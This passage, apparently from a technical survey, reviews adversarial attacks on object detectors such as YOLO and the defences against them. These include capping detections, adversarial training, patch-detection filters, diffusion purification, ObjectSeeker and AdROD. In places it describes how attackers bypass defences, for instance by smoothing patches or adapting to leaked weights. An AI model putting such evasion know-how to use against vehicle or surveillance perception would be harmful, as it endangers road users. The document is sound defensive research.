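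As one of their three defences, Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the second limit from 300 to 10, a value based on the largest number of objects in individual COCO images. Under attack, the number of boxes in the output fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal 5. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that this does not show that NMS ran faster. A limit of 10 guarantees at most 10 boxes whatever happens before it. The limit protects the tracker from a flood of boxes within a single frame, but it would also delete real objects on any street with more than 10 of them.

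The other two defences change the image before detection. A purifier, a network that removes perturbations, brought the count back to normal under all four attacks on YOLOv8n, and JPEG compression did so under three. Monteuuis and colleagues did not test either defence against attacks designed to get around it. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that such attacks defeated all twelve simple image-processing defences tested, including JPEG compression, in a different setting, where a device sends an image to a cloud server when its own result is uncertain.

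Lowering the first limit would reduce the number of comparisons in NMS. A cap of 1,000 boxes requires at most 499,500 comparisons, compared with about 32 million for 8,000 boxes. No study found in the survey measured NMS time under attack at different values of this cap, though the experiment would be easy. A lower cap would probably cause the detector to miss people in crowds. If 100 people each produce 15 candidates, a cap of 1,000 discards the 500 with the lowest scores, which may include every box on someone who is far away or half hidden. An attacker could also give the false boxes higher scores than the real ones, so that the cap discards the real objects first. Wang and colleagues object to fixed limits because a high limit lets false objects through and a low one rejects real objects in crowd counting and traffic monitoring.

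Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off for TrackFlood by capping the number of detections passed from the detector to ByteTrack. All delays in the table are for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Most detections allowed | Total time under attack | Share of clean detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | No cap | 1.08× | 100% |
| RT-DETR-l | 40 | 1.07× | 97% |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 1.01× | 42% |
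| YOLO26n | No cap | 1.17× | 100% |
| YOLO26n | 10 | 1.10× | 95% |
| YOLO26n | 5 | 1.03× | 67% |

For RT-DETR, the tightest cap removed a delay of about 7% but discarded more than half of the detections on clean images. The attack had caused no late frames with this tracker at this budget even without a cap, so the cap lost real objects without preventing any late frames. It might be worthwhile against the much larger floods at a budget of 32, but the researchers did not test the caps at that budget.

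## Retraining the detector on attacked images

Adversarial training means training or fine-tuning a detector on attacked images that keep their correct boxes and labels. Winter and colleagues consider it the defence with the most potential against many attacks at once. It also suits real-time use, because the retrained network usually keeps the same layers and needs no extra step for each frame. However, training takes longer, and the detector often loses some accuracy on clean images.

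### One training step

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for a high loss L inside the ordinary search for good parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum of L(x + δ, θ, y) over all |δ| ≤ ε].

The inner part finds the most harmful change δ to each image within the budget ε. The outer part adjusts the detector so that it does well in spite of that change. For one batch of street images, the training software works as follows:

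1. It runs the current detector on the images and calculates how the loss depends on each pixel.
2. It changes the pixels within the budget, once for FGSM or repeatedly for PGD.
3. It runs the detector on the changed images and compares the output with the original boxes and labels. A pedestrian whom the perturbation hides still counts as a pedestrian, so missing that person produces a large loss.
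4. It calculates how the loss depends on each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

Each update changes the detector's parameters, so the next batch needs new perturbations. With ten-step PGD, each update takes 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. Some studies save time by using a single-step attack. Others attack the training images once and reuse the stored results throughout training. This takes much less computation, but the detector never trains on attacks against its updated parameters.

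### Conflicting losses and rare classes

An image classifier usually has a single loss to attack, but in a detector the same change to a pixel can raise one loss term and lower another. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 0.03 and lowers the localisation loss by 0.02. An attack on the sum brightens the pixel because the total rises by 0.01, even though the change makes localisation slightly easier. Attacking only the classification loss avoids this conflict but does little to train the detector against misplaced boxes.

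Choi and Tian found signs of this conflict when they plotted many attacked versions of one KITTI image. Attacks on classification and attacks on localisation formed separate groups, while attacks on objectness overlapped with both. Their training method makes three single-step attacks on each image, one per loss term, and keeps the version with the highest total loss. It then updates YOLOv4 to reduce the sum of the losses on the clean and attacked images.

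The table gives mAP@50 for this method and simpler ones under a ten-step PGD attack on objectness, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 in both training and testing.

| Attacks used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Localisation | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Classification | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Objectness | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Whole loss | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Strongest of the three single-term attacks | 42.26 | 34.77 |

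The original detector scored 80.10 on clean KITTI images and 66.10 on clean COCO images, so the best method recovered 41% of the lost accuracy on KITTI and 29% on COCO. Training on objectness attacks was clearly best on KITTI, but all five methods scored within about three points of each other on COCO. Choi and Tian suggest that classification and localisation conflict more on KITTI. They report no clean scores for the retrained detectors, so the effect of retraining on clean-image accuracy is unknown.

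Unequal class frequencies cause a separate problem. If a street image contains 20 cars and one cyclist, and every object contributes equally to the loss, the cyclist accounts for less than 5% of it. The strongest attack on the total loss will mostly target the cars, so the detector gets little training on attacked cyclists. Winter and colleagues describe class-aware adversarial training, a remedy from 2021 that adds a term to the loss to compensate for the imbalance.

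### How much accuracy YOLOv3 recovered

Winter and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of attacks used for training. They attacked the Pascal VOC training photographs, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on each set of attacked images for 50 epochs (passes through the set). The attacks included CAA and EBAD, which change labels, and OSFD, which distorts the detector's internal features. The table gives mAP@50 on the VOC test photographs.

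| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
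| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at ε = 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD images raised the score under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1, while the clean score fell from 75.8 to 73.5. The recovery fraction is

(69.1 − 6.6) / (75.8 − 6.6) = 0.90.

Faster R-CNN recovered slightly less, 84%, and paid more for it, with its clean score falling from 79.3 to 74.5.

Training on weak attacks gave poor protection against strong ones. The detector trained on EBAD at ε = 10 lost only 0.4 points on clean images, but scored 39.3 when the same attack used ε = 50. Training at ε = 50 raised that score to 66.0 but lowered clean accuracy by 7.1 points. Training on one strong attack did not fully protect against another. The detector trained on OSFD scored 53.5 under the strongest EBAD setting, and replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised that score to 64.8 with almost no loss elsewhere.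 Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since EBAD disturbs labels and OSFD also disturbs location.

They also varied the share of attacked images in the training set and concluded that attacking all of them was more efficient. The evidence is strong for CAA training. The detector scored only 23.0 under OSFD when a quarter of the images were attacked, compared with 53.0 when all were. The share mattered much less for OSFD training, where attacking a quarter of the images recovered 83% of the score lost under OSFD.

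The OSFD-trained detectors had clean scores of 74.1, 71.8, 72.8 and 73.5 at shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, respectively. The dip at 50% has no obvious cause, so differences of one or two points in these experiments may be due to chance.

### Attacks built on the old detector

Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors with the same set of attacks as before and describe no new attacks on the retrained parameters. Their scores suggest that they also reused the old attacked images. The detector trained on EBAD at ε = 50 scored 68.7 on clean photographs but 70.0 on photographs attacked with EBAD at ε = 10. A competent new attack should not have raised the score, because an attacker with access to the detector could always leave a photograph unchanged.

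The 90% recovery therefore applies to an attacker who has the original YOLOv3 but not the retrained one. This is realistic because a company can download public weights, retrain them and keep the result private. The protection does not come only from changing the parameters, since fine-tuning on clean images also changed them, and the same OSFD images still reduced that detector's score to 8.3.

An attacker who obtains the retrained weights is in a much stronger position. Swearingen extracted a YOLOv5 model from a commercial surveillance camera, so keeping weights inside a product does not guarantee their secrecy. A new attack on the retrained YOLOv3 would probably reduce accuracy well below 69.1, but only a test could show by how much. Choi and Tian, who assume a white-box attacker, recovered at most 41%. The attacks, budgets and images behind the 41% and 90% figures all differ, so the gap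 cannot be attributed to the attacker's access alone.

### When attacker and defender take turns

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, let the attacker respond to each retraining. They first built a "first-order" patch that hides people from an ordinary YOLOv10b. They then retrained the detector on that patch, built a second-order patch against the retrained detector, and continued up to a fifth-order detector and sixth-order patches.

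The attack lowered the confidence for "person" in both of YOLOv10's heads. During retraining, each person in the COCO images had a 25% chance of receiving a patch. A much higher chance could teach the detector to treat the patch as part of a person and report people wherever a patch appears, while a much lower one would give too little protection.

Bayer and colleagues compared four training schemes. At each order, they built either one or three new training patches and either discarded the earlier patches or kept them in the training set. For testing, they built four more patches per order, which the detectors never saw in training, and scaled them to half the shorter side of a person's bounding box. They also pasted plain grey squares of the same size to measure the effect of covering part of a person.

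The ordinary detector's average precision for people, averaged over the ten COCO overlap thresholds, was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey squares. With one new patch per order and no earlier ones, the adversarial patches lowered the score by a further 0.10 on average, to about 0.42, and by 0.16 at worst, to about 0.36. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 after retraining.

Using three patches per order improved the results but showed that retraining could make a detector forget earlier patches. A second-order detector, for example, did worse against first-order patches than the first-order detector had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this. More rounds of retraining also tended to raise average accuracy, but no scheme restored it to the level measured with grey squares, let alone the level on clean images.

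One reason is that the attacker can choose from far more patches than the training set can cover. A patch of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, but the largest scheme had accumulated only 15 training patches by the fifth order. The detector also trained for 100 epochs against fixed patches, so it could learn to cope with those patterns without becoming robust to new ones. The inner maximisation, which builds the patches, ran once per order instead of once per update. Running it at every update would take very long, because a single patch took about three and a half hours to build on a fast graphics card.

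The set-up may account for some of the remaining loss. In retraining, the patches measured 75% to 90% of the shorter side of a person's box, but the test patches measured 50%. The attackers also rotated and tilted their patches while building them, whereas the defenders only resized them. Closer matching could recover more of the loss, but Bayer and colleagues caution that other settings could also produce stronger patches.

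Hardening one detector can help an attacker against others. Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. In the schemes without earlier patches, second-order patches did clearly more damage than first-order ones. A company that publishes a hardened model can therefore give attackers a better model for developing patches.

### Robust backbones and distillation

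Retraining can also start with the backbone, which developers normally train on clean photographs before building the detector around it. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), Li, Chen and Hu used backbones pretrained on attacked images, then fine-tuned the whole detector on attacked images too. They report significantly better robustness than earlier methods, without changing the detector's structure, and call such backbones essential. They also found that previous defences had given "a false sense of security".

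This approach is promising for YOLO because it adds no running time. However, pretrained parameters work only with the backbone design they were trained for, so a developer may have to repeat the compute-intensive pretraining for each YOLO version with a new backbone.

Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, in *KDAT* (2025), used knowledge distillation, in which one model teaches another, with two copies of a trained detector. The teacher stays fixed and receives clean images, while the student receives both the clean images and versions with patches. The student learns from the usual detection loss and three others that compare its internal features, class probabilities and an architecture-specific signal with the teacher's. For the feature comparison, the teacher receives an image with a black square in place of the patch, so that the student isn't trained to infer what the patch hides.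 If the student becomes better than the teacher on a clean image, it learns from its own output on that image instead.

In the COCO and INRIA tests, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues tuned the models on only 200 images. The table shows some of their mAP@50 results, with recovery fractions calculated from those results.

| Detector and images | Patch | Clean, before → after | Attacked, before → after | Recovery fraction |
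|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | DPatch, used in tuning | 0.589 → 0.613 | 0.352 → 0.501 | 63% |
| DETR, COCO | Google patch, unseen | 0.548 → 0.579 | 0.310 → 0.435 | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | DPatch, used in tuning | 0.483 → 0.506 | 0.229 → 0.344 | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | Google patch, unseen | 0.519 → 0.501 | 0.164 → 0.316 | 43% |
| Faster R-CNN, INRIA | Natural-looking patch, unseen | 0.951 → 0.961 | 0.397 → 0.914 | 93% |
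| Faster R-CNN, INRIA | Objectness patch of Thys and colleagues, unseen | 0.951 → 0.961 | 0.427 → 0.665 | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN, shop products | Printed DPatch | 0.969 → 0.956 | 0.568 → 0.788 | 55% |

Clean accuracy rose in most of these tests, but in the DPatch comparison, ordinary adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score on COCO from 0.483 to 0.351. Protection against unseen patches ranged from 43% to 93%. The result for printed patches is encouraging but is based on only 30 attacked test images.

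The COCO tests used only patches that had fooled the undefended detector. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues built new patches against the defended models, the attack needed an average of 351 steps instead of 325 for Faster R-CNN (8% more) and 426 instead of 384 for DETR (11% more). This would be little extra work for an attacker who has the weights.

This study includes no YOLO results for KDAT. The architecture-specific loss would need redesigning for a YOLO model, but the method may work without it, since removing it on DETR lowered the average score under attack only from 0.457 to 0.452.

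### Teaching the detector to recognise patches

A detector can also learn "patch" as an additional class. It then reports both the patch and the object behind it, which gives later software a warning that an ordinary missed detection does not. In *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) built such a detector, Ad_YOLO+, from YOLOv5x, the largest standard YOLOv5 model. They pasted patches onto objects in drone images, making each patch 30% of the size of the object's box, and added these images to COCO. Each training batch contained 80% clean and 20% attacked images, to preserve accuracy on clean images.

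In a simulated tracking task, Ad_YOLO+ reached an average precision of 71.44% on the attacked targets, compared with 8.76% for YOLOv5s. This comparison mixes the effects of retraining and model size, because YOLOv5s is a much smaller model. An undefended YOLOv5x would be the right baseline for measuring the effect of retraining.

Ad_YOLO+ also detected the patches with an average precision of 85.35% on the dataset its developers generated for adversarial training. But the detector must still find the objects, and Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that accuracy on the attacked object reflects a defence's performance better than accuracy at detecting patches.

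The obvious weakness of this defence is against patches that differ from the training examples. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues tested AD-YOLO, an earlier method with a patch class, on Faster R-CNN and the INRIA images. It raised accuracy under most of the natural-looking patches. However, it lowered accuracy from 0.427 to 0.326 under the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues, and from 0.951 to 0.750 on clean images. The test was run by the developers of a competing method and did not use a YOLO model, so it gives reason for caution about the approach but does not show how well Ad_YOLO+ works.

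### Whether small models benefit less

A 2022 study suggests that retraining helps small models less than larger ones. In *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, Canady, Zhou and colleagues trained YOLOv3 and the much smaller YOLOv3-tiny on VOC photographs and on copies attacked with four variants of TOG. Retraining raised YOLOv3's mAP under attack by up to 17 points, but YOLOv3-tiny's by only 1 to 2.

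The tiny model also had less accuracy to recover, since its clean score was only 20 to 25. But its gain was small even relative to that score. It gained 2 points, at most a tenth of its clean score, while YOLOv3 gained 17 points, more than a third of its clean score of about 45. Canady and colleagues suggest that the tiny model has too few parameters to benefit from the extra data.

Their training schedule is another possible explanation. They report 100 or 200 iterations for the tiny models and 50,000 for the full ones. If both figures use the same unit, the tiny models had barely begun to learn. The units may differ, because a clean score above 20 would be surprising after so little training from scratch. Either way, the comparison does not isolate model size.

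More recent results show that small models can benefit considerably. Wang and colleagues retrained YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s against latency attacks in 2025, and the models recovered 47% to 79% of the lost accuracy but scored 4 to 16 points lower on clean images. Limited capacity may therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary images rather than prevent a model from gaining robustness. Testing this would require retraining several sizes of one YOLO version on the same images, each until its accuracy stops improving, and then running new attacks against each retrained model.

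Retraining can also slightly affect speed, even though the network stays the same size. Canady and colleagues found that their retrained YOLOv3 models took longer per image than the ordinary ones. They suggest that the ordinary models were faster under attack because they detected fewer objects.

### New attacks, objects and conditions

Retraining protects best against stored attacks that resemble the training attacks or are weaker. Its protection against other kinds of attack is less predictable. For example, YOLOv3 trained on CAA scored 53.0 under OSFD, while Faster R-CNN with the same training scored 38.0.

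More varied training data helps. Zheng and colleagues used a dataset of more diverse patches to improve the average precision of existing patch defences by 15.09%. Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PBCAT* that patch-based training can also protect against adversarial textures, which cover a whole garment or object and were absent from training. Against one such texture, their method improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences. This is some of the best evidence that retraining can work against a new kind of physical attack.

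Retraining helps much less against an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing patch defences, which is consistent with the incomplete recovery on YOLOv10 and the small increase in effort that KDAT imposed. Developers should therefore assume that retraining loses much of its value once the new weights leak.

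There is little evidence on whether retraining protects object classes that were not attacked during training. Bayer and colleagues trained on all 80 COCO classes but attacked and measured only people, so their results don't show whether a detector hardened against patches on people would also find a patched truck. A developer could check this by leaving one class unattacked during training and attacking it in the test.

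The most direct evidence on new conditions comes from Canady and colleagues, who tested detectors against Poltergeist, an attack that uses sound to cause motion blur in a camera's picture. Some robustness carried over to this blur, but only YOLOv3 gained much. The best score was 28.6 mAP, for a YOLOv3 retrained on a random mix of clean and attacked images, compared with 14.3 for an ordinary one. Three versions of Faster R-CNN gained between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and YOLOv3-tiny scored zero with or without retraining.

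Winter and colleagues consider it an open question whether robustness learned on standard photographs holds when the weather, lighting or camera changes. A car maker would need to measure accuracy on both clean and attacked versions of its own night and rain footage, because accuracy on either could be much lower than a good average on VOC photographs suggests.

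## Defences added around a trained detector

A manufacturer can also defend a detector without retraining it, by adding software around it. Most of these defences alter the frame before the detector receives it, which researchers call input purification. Others run the detector on many versions of the frame, or generate many versions of the detector, and combine the outputs.

### Compressing and smoothing the frame

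The simplest example is JPEG compression, in which the software compresses and decompresses each frame before passing it to the detector. JPEG rounds off fine detail much more heavily than broad shapes, so it can erase faint noise spread across an image. A printed patch survives because its shapes are bold enough for a camera to pick up from a distance. When Wu and colleagues pasted a SysAdv patch onto stop signs in COCO photographs, it fooled YOLOv5 in 72.8% of the images without a defence and 75.1% with JPEG compression. Compression also lowered mAP@50 on clean images from 0.562 to 0.537.

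Local gradient smoothing (LGS) defends against adversarial patches by finding the regions of an image where brightness changes most sharply from one pixel to the next and smoothing them. The assumption is that a patch has more of these sharp changes than a natural scene, but lettering, foliage and packaging have many too, so LGS also smooths them. It lowered the same YOLOv5's score on clean images to 0.472.

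An attacker can also make the patch smoother. Many already do, because the total variation term that helps a printed pattern survive distance also smooths it. Wu and colleagues made a smooth version of SysAdv, and LGS gave no protection against it. The success rate was 37.5% without the filter and 41.4% with it. However, smoothing weakened the patch so much that an attacker facing LGS would have done better with the original, which still succeeded in 52.1% of images. Zheng and colleagues are more pessimistic about LGS and consider it easy to bypass by adding smoothness to the attack's objective.

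### Rebuilding the frame with a trained model

A trained network can replace these fixed rules. One example is the autoencoder described earlier, which recovered about 5% of the lost mAP. Diffusion models are more powerful. They are trained to remove added noise from ordinary photographs in small steps, which teaches them what natural images look like. As a defence, they apply some of these steps to a frame that may contain an attack.

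The danger is that the network changes the scene along with the perturbation. DiffPIR, a diffusion method for repairing images, limits this by alternating between two operations. The network first proposes a cleaner image x₀. The software then looks for an image x that stays close to both the proposal and the camera's frame y:

minimise ‖y − x‖² + ρ‖x − x₀‖².

The new pixel value is the weighted average (y + ρx₀) / (1 + ρ). If a pixel has the value y = 200 in the frame, the network proposes x₀ = 100 and ρ = 3, the new value is 125. A small ρ leaves more of the perturbation in place, while a large ρ lets the network alter real details more.

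### Which defences helped OpenPilot and YOLOv8

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested filters, diffusion and retraining as defences on two tasks. YOLOv8 detected stop signs in still images, and Supercombo, the neural network in OpenPilot, estimated the distance to the car ahead in driving video. The attacks included random noise, FGSM and Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

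The table shows mAP@50 for stop signs. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Randomisation resizes or pads the image at random, or adds noise.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Median blurring | 94.6 | 85.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
| Randomisation | 83.0 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 87.4 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 70.2 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
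| Diffusion (DiffPIR) | 99.5 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 93.7 |
| Retraining on a mix of attacks | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |

Diffusion did best throughout, and median blurring worked well against noise and FGSM. However, random noise did far more damage than Auto-PGD, which is normally one of the stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues relate this to the simplicity of detecting a single class. Auto-PGD may also have been poorly adapted to this detector. Either way, the largest gains show that these methods remove noise, which is easier than stopping an effective attack. Median blurring gained only half a point against RP2, the sticker attack.

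For the distance task, Chen and colleagues confined the attacks to the image of the car ahead. The next table gives the average error in metres, relative to the model's estimate on the clean frame. A positive error means the car seems farther away than it should, which is the more dangerous direction.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, car within 20 m | Auto-PGD, car at 60–80 m | Random noise, car within 20 m | Random noise, car at 60–80 m |
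|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | 4.5 | −24.2 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −2.6 |
| Diffusion (DiffPIR) | 5.0 | −3.8 | −1.1 | −5.3 |
| Retraining on a mix of attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −43.0 |

Randomisation, diffusion and retraining each cut the error at close range from about 35 metres to between 5 and 6 metres. Median blurring, which was useful for signs, hardly helped here.

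Chen and colleagues report no clean-image results for the filters or for diffusion, but random noise is a fair substitute for clean images in this task because it barely affected the undefended model. Randomisation was harmful by that measure, making a car 60 to 80 metres away seem 24 metres closer, which could cause needless braking. Its errors were nearly the same under every attack, between 4.5 and 5.0 metres at close range and between −21 and −24 metres at long range. Randomisation seems to have removed the attack along with much of the information the model needs to judge distance. Diffusion had a milder version of the same problem.

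The −43.0 for retraining at long range may be a mistake, because the same model was off by no more than 1.5 metres at that range under three stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues treat it as a real loss of accuracy. Positive and negative errors can also cancel in the averages, so a value near zero does not show that individual estimates were accurate.

Retraining YOLOv8 on one attack could make it less robust to another. After training on RP2 images, it scored 40.8 under FGSM, down from 72.7 before retraining. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, kept clean accuracy above 99 but raised the score under FGSM only to between 76 and 80.

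### Finding the patch and removing it

If the software can find the patch and remove it, it doesn't need to repair the whole frame. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a small network, the segmenter, to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Their defence, SAC, marks pixels with a probability above 0.5, expands the marked area to a full square and blacks it out before passing the frame to the detector.

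SAC fills out the square because an attacker may fool the segmenter about part of the patch. It compares the marked pixels with every possible square of certain sizes and blacks out each square that differs from them by at most a fraction γ of the square's area. If γ is 0.2, the segmenter can be wrong about 2,000 pixels and SAC will still cover the whole of a 100 × 100 patch. This is a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the patch is a square of one of those sizes and the segmenter's errors stay within the limit, which is not guaranteed.

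Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of pixels with the value v. A region of one colour has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally among 16 values has an entropy of 4. PAD uses Segment Anything, a large general-purpose model that outlines objects, to find regions whose content does not fit their surroundings.

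How well these methods work depends heavily on who tests them and on what. Liu and colleagues report that SAC raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on attacked COCO images from 14.4 to 45.0, compared with 49.0 on clean images, a recovery fraction of 88%. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, who were promoting their own retraining method, obtained much lower figures with the same type of detector. The table shows their mAP@50 for the DPatch attack, with recovery fractions calculated from the undefended detector's clean score.

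| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Recovery | Shop products, clean | Shop products, printed patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.229 | – | 0.969 | 0.568 | – |
| LGS | 0.433 | 0.278 | 19% | 0.795 | 0.618 | 12% |
| SAC | 0.483 | 0.315 | 34% | 0.969 | 0.568 | 0% |
| PAD | 0.420 | 0.359 | 51% | 0.649 | 0.493 | −19% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.494 | 0.279 | 20% | 0.987 | 0.681 | 28% |

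PAD did best on COCO but made the detector worse on shop products, with or without a patch. It may mistake colourful packaging for patches. Zheng and colleagues found a similar fault when they photographed printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away, with PAD sometimes classifying people as patches and removing them. In their digital tests on pedestrians, PAD was among the best defences, raising average precision across 11 detectors from 30.7 to 76.1. LGS reached 71.6, SAC 60.9 and Jedi 58.9. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to locate patches, reached 56.2 overall but lowered YOLOv7's score from 65.1 to 56.5.

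SAC had no effect on the printed shop patches. Wu and colleagues also found that four attacks on stop signs had identical success rates with and without SAC, but SAC cut the success rate of a square patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4%. The stop-sign patches had irregular shapes and more realistic textures, unlike the noisy squares that SAC was designed to remove.

Fixed filters and patch finders look for sharp edges, disorder or a familiar shape, but a patch can often fool the detector without having the feature a given defence looks for. Jedi raised the success rate of the smooth SysAdv patch from 37.5% to 48.3%, perhaps because it removed parts of the real sign.

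SAC also does little against natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs. With two kinds that Zheng and colleagues tested, pedestrian detection scored 73.5 and 71.2, and SAC changed these scores by less than 0.2 points. They attribute this to training data that covers too few kinds of patch. Retraining SAC on their larger collection supports this explanation, as it raised the score against AdvCloak, a pattern absent from the training images, from 4.2 to 71.3. The usual explanation is that natural-looking patches contain less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference.

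### Masking with a proof

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against a patch without having to find it. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the frame and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked frames. It then runs an ordinary detector on these and on the original. If a line does not cross the patch, blacking out the side that contains the patch removes it completely. If the detector finds the object in what remains, the attacker cannot prevent that detection.

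The same object then appears in many masked frames, and the software has to remove duplicates without creating a new vulnerability. It discards a box from a masked frame only if a box of the same class from the original frame covers more than 60% of it. It groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one large box.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box covers 20,000 pixels, and with the patch masked the detector finds only the right half, 10,000 pixels. If that box survives, the output covers at least half of the pedestrian. If a box from the original frame displaces it, that box must cover more than 6,000 of the same pixels. Even in this worst case, the output contains a "person" box over more than 30% of the pedestrian. In general, the covered share exceeds

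(0.6 × |m| − |m outside g|) / |g|,

where m is the box found in the masked frame, g is the true box and the bars denote area. Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if this value is above zero for every patch position they consider.

The guarantee covers one object in one image. No single patch of a stated size and shape, whatever its colours, can stop the software from reporting a box of the right class that overlaps the object. In the main tests any overlap counts, so the box may cover the whole image. The attacker may also still be able to add false boxes. Checking the guarantee requires the object's true position, so developers can measure how many objects it protects in a labelled test set, but it cannot be checked on live frames from a car.

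The table shows the share of objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the image, about 64 × 64 pixels in a 640 × 640 frame. The detector, a one-stage model called YOLOR, was set to find 80% of the objects on clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% on COCO. "Far" means more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object.

| Images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it | Clean average precision, before → after |
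|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% | 94.3 → 92.9 |
| COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 70.3 → 69.3 |
| KITTI | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% | 93.2 → 92.9 |

The defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly. But most of the attacks in earlier sections put the pattern on the sign, vehicle or person, where the proof covers only 10% to 18% of objects. A patch in the middle of a small object leaves little of the object to detect, whichever side the software masks. Two patches are harder still to defend against, and in a small test with two half-sized patches on VOC images, the certified share for patches on the object was 5.1%.

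An object without a certificate may still be detected under attack, because the proof assumes the worst possible patch. But in tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker did little against real patch attacks. It lowered SysAdv's success rate on stop signs from 72.8% to 65.1% and had no effect on a patch in a fixed position on cars.

### Many detectors made from one

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, generates a new group of detectors for each frame instead of looking for a patch. This group replaces the single detector that the attacker can study.

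The software first draws a set of random numbers. A generator network turns these into small changes to the weights of an ordinary detector. If a layer has the weights Θ, the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA,

where A and B are thin matrices. For a layer of 256 × 256 weights, Θ contains 65,536 numbers. AdROD uses matrices with one side of length 4, so A and B contain only 2,048 numbers between them. With this shortcut, the generator for a small YOLOv5 needs about 10 million parameters instead of 635 million.

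The same random numbers also determine how the software scrambles the frame for each generated detector. It divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, using a different order for red, green and blue. A patch that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels therefore reaches each detector in a different form.

The detector has to be trained to handle shuffled images. When Wu and colleagues shuffled images for an ordinary YOLOv5, its clean mAP@50 fell from 0.562 to 0.132 and SysAdv became more successful. They therefore trained the generator on clean COCO images, using the usual detection loss and a penalty for producing detectors with similar weights. Training took about ten hours on one GPU. AdROD needs no attacked images, but changing the base detector requires training a new generator.

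Weight changes and shuffling work much better together. In a version that kept every box reported by any of ten detectors, SysAdv succeeded in 61.3% of images with weight changes alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both. But this version also kept every detector's false alarms, and its clean score fell to 0.424.

Measuring how much the detectors disagree solves most of this problem. Suppose ten detectors examine a patched stop sign, and five give it an objectness score of 0.7 while the other five give it 0.1. The average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.09. If all ten give a shadow a score of 0.4, the average is the same but the variance is zero. Wu and colleagues found that the detectors tend to disagree about attacked objects, as with the sign, and agree about ordinary false alarms, as with the shadow. The software's continuous mode, AdROD-I, keeps boxes with a confidence of at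 least 0.5. Below that, it keeps only those at the ten positions where the detectors disagree most. It then adds the original detector's output. The clean score recovered to 0.541, with no loss of protection.

YOLO versions without an objectness score would need another measure of disagreement, and Wu and colleagues tested only YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

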